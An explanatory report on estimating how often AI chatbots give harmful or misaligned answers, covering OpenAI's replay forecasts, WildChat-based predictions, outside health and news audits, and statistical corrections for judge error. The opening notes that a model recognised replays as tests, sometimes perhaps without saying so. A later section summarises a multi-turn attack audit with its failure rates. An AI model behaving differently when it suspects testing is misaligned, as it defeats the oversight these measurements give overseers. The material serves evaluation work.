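Astra also seemed to recognise the replays as tests more often. Its written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models generated the original traffic, so part of the gap between it and Astra's replays may come from Astra being more alert to tests in general. OpenAI puts more weight on a head-to-head comparison in which the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's replay for the real transcript 42.6% of the time. But Sol may miss clues that Astra notices.

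When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it knew OpenAI was testing it. But the exclusion can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so in writing, and Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

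Williams and colleagues checked the method only on OpenAI's models. Another developer using it would have to compare forecasts with its own traffic, since its replay environment and users would be different. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations doesn't provide that comparison, because it rated answers people had already received.

### The gap for health advice

The 20 behaviours do not include wrong health advice. In the warfarin example, the judge flagged the invented search, but the advice was correct. If GPT-5.4 had mistakenly approved the ibuprofen without deception, the judge might have reported nothing.

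The judge applies the fabricated-facts category only when the model's reasoning indicates that the information is false. Concealed uncertainty covers answers that present incomplete information as certain, so it would catch some bad health advice, but not honest mistakes made without any uncertainty to conceal. The self-harm and mental-health categories cover unsafe help with self-harm and answers that reinforce delusions, mania or paranoia, but not a wrong dose or a blood clot treated as a muscle strain.

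OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra report separate tests of health and factual accuracy on difficult or user-flagged conversations, so they don't forecast how often ordinary users will receive dangerous advice.

Replaying real conversations could also estimate how often a model gives dangerous health advice. OpenAI describes replay as a general technique for predicting any property of a model in use, so a team could add "health advice with potential for severe harm" as another category. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health, so replaying 200,000 conversations would produce about 10,000 health answers. If one in a thousand were dangerous, the judge would have about ten to find, so the team would probably want a larger sample. Doctors would also have to check the judge's labels. OpenAI already flags possible factual errors in live health conversations, so it may already have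 much of the software it would need.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to OpenAI's private logs can replay WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators collected the chats by giving free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final answers for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the rates in real ChatGPT use.

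Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful to a researcher with no other source of real questions, but it's too imprecise to detect a change of 20% or 30%.

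*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it reports an average error of roughly a factor of three. It also reports that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about one to 110.

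People who agreed to publish their conversations in 2023 may have avoided sensitive subjects, and they used much weaker models. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Most of the sample is very different from a conversation in which someone spends an hour describing symptoms to ChatGPT and uploading test results.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the judge uses to detect some kinds of dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to only 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

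Forecasts were least accurate for six behaviours that the researchers associate with agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these behaviours about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure may refer to a different measure, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, a group made up mostly of these six. But a separate statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors for the six. They include fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty, which are among the main ways a model can mislead people, so WildChat is weakest for predicting some of the behaviours that matter most for everyday harm.

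A public set of prompts makes it possible to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They gave the grader no fixed list of behaviours, because developers have different rules on permitted content.

They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. This close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary behaviour may indicate how a model acts when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common faults such as made-up facts and poor judgement about refusals may determine much of a model's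 Petri score, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

An OpenAI model was also grading OpenAI's rivals. It could favour answers that follow OpenAI's policies, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Anthropic's Petri ranking is better evidence against such a bias, since a judge that strongly favoured OpenAI's models should have ranked them higher than Petri did. However, that agreement covers only 11 of the 15 models, and a judge can put models in the right order while exaggerating the differences between them. Using judges from several developers and checking them against human labels on the same answers would make the comparison between models more convincing.

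## Auditing a model from outside

Researchers outside the provider can't sample its logs, so they have to find questions elsewhere, put them to the model and grade the answers. The advantage is independence, because the provider doesn't choose the questions or decide which results to publish. But an outside audit measures how often the model gives bad answers to the auditor's questions, in the version of the product the auditor tested. Both the questions and the version can differ a lot from those in everyday use.

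### Finding realistic questions

Search data is one of the best public records of what people want to know, and people don't write searches to make a model fail. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, took 25 search terms about phimosis (a tight foreskin) from Google Trends, which shows what people search for, and submitted 15 of them unchanged to four chatbots. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy.

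People phrase searches differently from messages to a chatbot. Someone with a swollen calf might search for "calf pain after flight", but tell a chatbot their age, when the swelling started and which muscle they think they pulled. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, and its figures imply that only about 8% of the searches in its sample were phrased as questions. A short search term gives the model less information than a patient's message to a chatbot would, and fewer mistaken beliefs to agree with.

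Public collections of chats such as WildChat contain real messages to chatbots, but the messages are old and come from volunteers. Experts can also write test questions. A doctor, for example, can describe an emergency that might appear once in many thousands of real messages, and decide the right answer in advance. But the doctor also decides how common emergencies are in the test, so the test doesn't show how common they are in real use.

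Surveys of how often people ask about each subject can partly correct for an audit whose mix of questions differs from the public's. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 60% of questions about stem cells and 20% of questions about cancer. An auditor who asks equal numbers of each would report a rate of 40%. If the public asks 50 questions about cancer for every one about stem cells, the weighted rate is about 21%.

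### The app or the programming interface

An auditor can type questions into the consumer app or send them through the programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own products. The API is more convenient, since a script can send thousands of questions to a named version of a model with fixed settings. But the public uses the app, where the provider may add hidden instructions, web search and safety filters, and may decide which model answers.

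In *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman of McGill University compared the apps of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with the APIs of the first three. They made 420 multi-turn attacks in English and French, 60 on each app and API, to try to elicit six kinds of content covered by a Canadian online safety bill, such as material encouraging a child to self-harm. The systems produced the harmful content in full in 145 of the attacks (35%).

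ChatGPT's app failed in 38% of attacks and its API in 62%, but Steel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the app's extra safeguards or a change of model explained the difference. The app mostly used GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. Gemini's app did slightly worse than its API, at 67% against 62%. Meta AI's app failed in only 5% of attacks, largely because a filter blocked harmful requests before the model could answer.

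Steel and colleagues' study is red-teaming, though they present it as an audit of products that millions of Canadians use daily. The 35% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often these products fail in everyday use. It also depends on which systems they included, and would be about 23% without Gemini's app and API. Results varied by language too, with Gemini's API failing in 77% of English attacks and 47% of French ones.

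Auditors also have to choose between free and paid versions. By Faisal's figures, fewer than a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a subscription, but subscribers may get a stronger model and send more messages each. An auditor who wants a rate for all answers would have to test both versions and estimate how many answers each gives.

### Repeated runs and dates

Because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, auditors should ask at least some questions several times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Repeats show whether a bad answer was a fluke or the model's usual response. However, an auditor who can grade 1,000 answers will usually learn more about the overall rate of bad answers from 1,000 questions asked once than from 100 asked ten times, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong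 again.

A chatbot's stated confidence does little to identify its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, and 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies in which a chatbot advised less urgent care than the person needed.

Auditors should also record the test date, the country, the plan and the model name the app displayed. Luo and colleagues reported much of this, including that they ran their test on 1 July 2026 and that ChatGPT showed the name GPT-5.5. The publication date can be a poor guide to the models' age. Two health audits that made news in 2026 tested chatbots from February 2025 and autumn 2024, so their rates may not hold for current products.

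### Questions written to strain the models

One of those two audits appeared in the journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) 50 questions each. Two experts in each subject graded the answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if the person followed it without professional guidance. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

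The questions resembled common health queries, but the researchers designed them to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They also chose subjects in which misinformation is common, dividing the questions equally among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, although few people ask about stem cells as often as they ask about food.

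Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other 9. If half the questions were open-ended, 32% of the answers to those were highly problematic, compared with 7% of the answers to closed questions. The researchers could have reported any overall rate between 7% and 32% for the same chatbots by changing the mix of questions.

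Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) makes the same point, but argues that the test still reflects real use because most people use free versions and don't word their questions carefully. That argument is weak because a question can be careless, such as "calf hurts, what do I do", without pushing the chatbot towards misinformation. Some people do ask loaded questions, such as which stem-cell clinic can cure their arthritis, but we can't judge how well the test reflects everyday use without knowing how many.

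"Problematic" is also a broad category, and the rate can depend on whether it counts all inaccurate or misleading statements or only potentially harmful advice. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a test of newer chatbots on a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers (18.2%), but none met its definition of potentially harmful advice.

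### A competition with a prize for harm

The audit from autumn 2024 is better known for Penn State's reassuring announcement that chatbots answer everyday health questions from general users with nearly 76% accuracy. The underlying study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), describes a week-long university competition in which 34 students, staff and faculty submitted 212 answers from four models. Some participants asked about their own real or imagined symptoms, while others posed as doctors seeking help with a case. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves, so only one physician graded each answer.

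These questions are closer to everyday use than ones written to strain a model, but the competition's prizes influenced what people submitted. The organisers gave $1,000 to the entry with the best ratings and $1,000 to the participant whose entries were rated most harmful. This gave some participants a reason to look for excellent answers and others a reason to provoke dangerous ones. It isn't clear which effect was stronger, so the 76% could be too high or too low.

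The overall accuracy score also mostly reflects one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which participants used for 140 of the 212 answers. Of those 140, 73.6% were accurate. GPT-4o scored 84.6%, but on only 26 answers, and Llama 3 scored 50% on six. If participants had mostly used GPT-4o, the university might have announced a figure above 80%.

The physicians' ratings for harm are more worrying than the headline result. The physicians scored each answer from 0 to 5 for validity and for harm. Mingole and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3 for validity, and as harmful if it scored above 2 for harm. They found that 23.8% of answers were inaccurate and 32.7% were harmful, so at least 8.9% must have been both accurate and harmful, perhaps because they left something out. However, a 3 for harm meant "average", and physicians may have interpreted that differently, which can't be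 checked because only one physician rated each answer.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

In a widely discussed outside audit, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They tested the web app between 9 and 11 January and published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a misleading comment about how serious the symptoms were, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care.

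For each of the 960 prompts, the app had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. It recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies. It recommended more care than needed in 64.8% of non-urgent cases, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers. The 64 answers cover only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

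| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged answers |
| --- | --- |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

The 16 answers in each row are about the same case. A model that classifies an asthma attack as able to wait when the patient is a man will usually do the same when the patient is a woman, so the second answer adds little information and the sixteenth adds almost nothing. The study therefore has 30 scenarios, rather than 960, for measuring triage in general, and four vignettes on two conditions for measuring how often the app misses emergencies.

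The choice of those two conditions largely determined the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 answers. If the main test had used the stroke instead of the asthma attack, the headline rate would have been 5 of 64, or 8%. Pooling all six conditions gives 33 of 192, or 17%. None of these figures is the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the six conditions were not a sample of what its users describe.

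Running each vignette 16 times is a good way to learn whether irrelevant details change the advice. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time when the patient passed on a misleading comment, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and 3.3% otherwise. Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for the clustering of answers within vignettes in testing these effects. They found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data couldn't rule out a meaningful one.

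Another finding depends less on the choice of emergencies. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a suicide helpline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none of 16 when the prompt also included normal test results. This is a clear fault, since normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts safe. The banner is part of the app, so an audit through the API would have missed this fault.

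The researchers' press release, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), states that about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health daily. OpenAI had given that figure for people asking health questions across all of ChatGPT, and it told Medical Economics that only a limited number of users had access to ChatGPT Health. Multiplying 52% by 40 million would therefore combine a rate from two illnesses with the number of people using a different product.

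### The same cases in a different format

OpenAI objected mainly to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt told the app to choose one of four letters and not to ask clarifying questions, but OpenAI says it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that if the app misses emergencies when clinicians describe them clearly, it is unlikely to do better with patients who leave things out.

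In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format affected the results. They ran one of the 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes through the APIs of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared the original prompt with three alternatives that kept the medical facts the same. When a model answered in prose, two LLM judges converted its advice into one of the four letters.

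| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across formats, but the rate of missed emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Part of the problem is that the scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". When a patient had symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges often scored this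 advice as the less urgent option. A physician who reviewed examples of it considered it safe.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found an under-triage rate of 16.7%, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health and used only one version of each vignette, so their result doesn't show that the true rate is 17% instead of 52%. On those same versions, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four emergencies. The fairer comparison with their 16.7% is therefore 25%, though that figure is based on only four answers.

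Their results also reproduce part of the original finding. In the symptoms-only asthma case, the models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers to the original prompt, and no more often in any other format. Doctors disagree about whether the other answers were mistakes. The three physicians in the original study, who assigned urgency levels independently and with high agreement across the 60 vignettes, classed this case as an emergency. The physician who reviewed answers for the replication didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences.

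There is also no good evidence that the models do better when people write naturally. Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that they do in an earlier version of their paper, after an experiment with their own cases. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. But with the original study's cases, the models did slightly worse with natural wording and prose answers than with the original prompt, and the team withdrew the general claim. Format can evidently raise or lower the rate.

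Neither team let the patient reply. In the replication, about 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient would have to check or report, so the grader was scoring unfinished conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies, which would let a model ask questions while keeping the test the same for every model. OpenAI could also answer its own objection by publishing how often ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies in full conversations.

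A newer test avoids some of these problems by accepting more than one level of urgency for some cases and counting answers with no clear recommendation separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* graded 150 answers from each of three chatbots to questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among each chatbot's 50 answers on high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. A company could cite its overall rate while its critics cited the high-risk rate from the same study, which is about 1.7 times as high.

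### News and web search

The largest outside audit of news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. That figure includes serious sourcing problems, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The graders were journalists from the broadcasters. They know the subject well, but their employers want regulators to act against AI companies, so a second set of graders with no stake in the result would help.

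The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier and found significant issues in 51% of answers. The EBU compared only the BBC's results across the two rounds and found that the rate had fallen to 37%. The second round's overall rate of 45% isn't comparable with the earlier 51%, because that round covered many more broadcasters. The EBU doesn't appear to have published a newer round, and in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

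Unlike the EBU's test, a smaller one from August 2026 had a comparison condition. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Thirty loaded questions can't show how often either misleads people, but the comparison shows that a chatbot with a worrying error rate may still be better than what people would otherwise use.

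Many people now see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results for its 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The startup Oumi tested them for *The New York Times* with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google changed the underlying model.

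Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the overviews' claims. Only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, so about 52% were correct but made at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, because Oumi compared each claim with the passages Google linked to, and Google's model may have used text from elsewhere.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's models score about the same on SimpleQA as on a corrected version, with a difference of about 3%. This largely answers the first objection but not the second, because the corrected version is a subset of the same questions. The second objection also applies to The Decoder's estimate of millions of wrong answers every hour, which assumes that overviews fail as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

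Such an estimate should also count only the searches that showed an AI overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that an overview appeared for 13.7% of searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Applying the 9% error rate to all searches would therefore overstate the number of errors people saw.

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using real searches. To detect errors without a list of correct answers, they compared Google's AI Overviews with its featured snippets, which are excerpts from web pages, when both appeared for the same search. The two were inconsistent in 33% of these cases. When they conflict, at least one is likely to be wrong or incomplete, but the figure doesn't show which one or whether the error could hurt anyone.

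### Which rates can be compared

| Audit | Questions | Models tested | Denominator | Headline rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiller and colleagues, *BMJ Open* | 50 written to strain the models | February 2025 | 250 answers | 49.6% problematic, 19.6% highly |
| Mingole and colleagues | Real or imagined concerns from 34 volunteers | Autumn 2024 | 212 answers | 23.8% inaccurate |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Vignettes by clinicians | January 2026 | 64 answers to four emergency vignettes | 51.6% under-triaged |
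| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | The same four vignettes, in four formats | 2026 | 24 or 48 answers per format | 16.7% to 50% under-triaged |
| EBU and BBC | News and current affairs | 2025 | Answers from four assistants | 45% with a significant issue |
| Oumi | SimpleQA | February 2026 | AI Overviews it could assess | 9% incorrect |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 real searches | 2025 | Result pages with both an overview and a snippet | 33% inconsistent |
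| Steel and colleagues | Multi-turn attacks | 2026 | 420 attacks | 35% produced harmful content |

(The dates for the EBU, Hu, Fraile Navarro and Steel audits are years of publication.)

Comparisons are safest when the questions, the grading and the definition of a bad answer stay the same. The fall from 51% to 37% in the BBC's results and the improvement in AI Overviews from 85% to 91% roughly meet this standard, as do comparisons between chatbots in the respiratory test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' four formats can be compared with one another, although letters and prose were scored differently. In the McGill audit, readers can compare how often the providers' APIs resisted the same attacks, but the gap between ChatGPT's app and API also reflects a change of model.

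Comparing different rows of the table is much less reliable. The first two rows both cover health answers from around the same time, but Tiller and colleagues found twice the rate of bad answers that Mingole and colleagues found in slightly older models. This is more likely because Tiller and colleagues asked harder questions and used a broader definition of a bad answer than because chatbots got that much worse at health questions in a few months.

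None of the eight rates measures how often models harm people in everyday use. Hu and colleagues came closest in their choice of questions, because real people had typed all 1,508 of their searches, but they measured inconsistency instead of harm. An outside team could draw real health questions at random from a public source, ask them in the free app, and have doctors grade the answers for their potential to cause severe harm.

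## Turning labels into a rate with an error bar

Once graders have labelled a sample, the rate is easy to calculate, but it is harder to work out how far it could be from the true rate. When a harm is rare, the graders' mistakes often affect the estimate more than chance in the sampling does.

### How many answers to label

If a team draws answers at random and labels them all correctly, the number it needs is

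n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the team's best guess at the rate, e is the margin of error it wants, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. To measure a 5% rate to within one percentage point, the team needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 answers.

| Expected rate | Margin of error (percentage points) | Answers needed | Harmful answers among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
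| 5% | 1 | 1,825 | 91 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 9,500 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 960,000 | 96 |

The margin in every row is a fifth of the rate, and the team always needs to find a little over 90 harmful answers. To halve the margin, the team needs to find four times as many.

Comparing two models takes even more labels. A team needs about 350,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.08%. Asking both models the same questions can reduce this number, because some questions are hard for any model and their effect partly cancels out in the comparison.

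The formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a few harmful answers. With one harmful answer in 1,000, its interval starts below zero. The Wilson method, which Sharma and colleagues used for their Claude rates, gives about 0.02% to 0.56%.

### When a sample contains no harmful answers

Suppose reviewers read 100,000 random answers and find none harmful. If the true rate were 0.003%, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none, so the result rules out only rates higher than that. The general version is called the rule of three, which says that when none of n answers is harmful, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. At 18 billion messages a week, a rate of 0.003% would mean 540,000 harmful answers a week.

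The rule assumes that reviewers would recognise every harmful answer. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.006%.

Williams and colleagues set an upper limit of one in 35,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, roughly seven times higher than the rule of three would give. Their limit is higher because they allowed for the audit missing any behaviour that appears fewer than ten times, and for as many as ten new behaviours. These allowances are reasonable when software is searching for something nobody has defined in advance.

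### When false alarms outnumber real cases

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity flags 0.076% of conversations, the rate Sharma and colleagues reported for severe reality distortion potential. This is how 100,000 conversations would divide.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
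| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| Harmless | 50 | 99,921 | 99,971 |
| Total | 76 | 99,924 | 100,000 |

About two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, and the true rate is 0.029%. The two error rates are illustrative, because Sharma and colleagues didn't report their judge's sensitivity or specificity for severe cases.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, calculates the true rate from the observed one:

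true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example it is (0.00076 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1), or 0.029%.

Small changes in specificity greatly affect the corrected rate. At a specificity of 99.99%, the corrected rate would be 0.073%. At 99.92%, the expected number of false alarms would exceed the total number of flags the judge raised, and the formula would give a negative rate. Sensitivity has much less effect. Cutting it from 90% to 60% would raise the corrected rate only from 0.029% to 0.043%.

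Establishing a specificity this high takes many labels. Sharma and colleagues checked their judge on 50 conversations, including extra severe ones. Even if it had raised no false alarms on 50 harmless conversations, the rule of three would still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 6%. To show a rate below 0.05%, a judge would have to label about 6,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Screening makes this easier because only 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations reached the main judge. It could have wrongly flagged about 0.7% of those and still produced only 50 false alarms per 100,000 conversations overall.

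Social media companies have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable, and it treats a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the flagged items. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the Claude example, the assumed false-alarm rate is two-thirds of the measured rate.

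Even more common categories can be badly overestimated. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a language model to identify conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves. The model found 78% of the conversations that human readers put in this category, but the readers agreed with only 35% of its picks, so it counted about 2.2 times as many as they did. The paper treats its estimate for this category as a "noisy upper bound".

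### Including the judge's errors in the interval

A judge can label a million answers cheaply, which nearly eliminates sampling uncertainty but doesn't reduce uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction that accounts for both uncertainties.

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling alone would give the corrected rate of 0.029% a margin of error of about 0.005 percentage points. If the team estimated specificity from 10,000 harmless conversations, five of which the judge wrongly flagged, and sensitivity from 100 harmful ones, a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' formula would give a margin of about 0.05 points. The true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.08%.

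The team might have got a more precise estimate by using only expert labels. If experts labelled 10,000 random conversations, the margin would be about 0.03 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a judge gives a more precise estimate than expert labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If half of all answers are harmful, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs to be about 85% accurate to improve precision. If 0.1% are harmful, their formula implies that it needs to be about 99.9% accurate.

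They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

### Choosing which answers experts read

Expert labels are expensive, so a team can use the judge to choose which answers experts label. In two-stage sampling, the judge labels a large random sample and experts then label part of it. If the team divides the sample into groups and has experts read a different share of each, the sampling is also stratified. In this example, a judge has sorted a million answers by risk and doctors have read 7,300 of them.

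| Judge's risk score | Answers | Doctors read | Harmful answers found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| Medium | 19,000 | 1,900 | 10 | 100 |
| Low | 980,000 | 4,900 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors found 210 harmful answers among the 7,300 they read, or 2.9%. That figure far overstates the rate across all answers, because they read half of the high-risk answers but only one in 200 of the low-risk ones. To correct for this, the team counts each high-risk answer as two, each medium-risk answer as ten and each low-risk answer as 200. This gives an estimate of 500 harmful answers in a million, or 0.05%.

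The low-risk group is still the main source of uncertainty. By the rule of three, it could contain up to 600 harmful answers, more than the other two groups combined. One harmful answer among the 4,900 would have raised the estimate from 500 to 700. If doctors had read only the high-risk answers, they could not have known this. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash had this weakness.

Pinterest uses a more flexible version. Every item has some chance of being sampled, and that chance rises with the item's views and risk score. Dobi and colleagues weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance. The risk score affects only which items they sample, not how they label them, so if the score becomes less accurate, the confidence interval widens but the estimate stays unbiased.

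### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label. The team takes the judge's rate on a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on a small sample that experts have also labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large samples this gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

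Suppose a judge flags 6.0% of 50,000 random answers. Doctors label another 1,000 random answers and find 50 harmful ones, or 5.0%. The judge flags 62 of the same 1,000, 45 of them harmful and 17 not. It overestimates the rate on this sample by 1.2 percentage points, so the team subtracts 1.2 from 6.0 and reports 4.8%.

The margin of error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the doctors' labels alone. Without the judge, doctors would have had to label about 2,000 answers to get the same precision.

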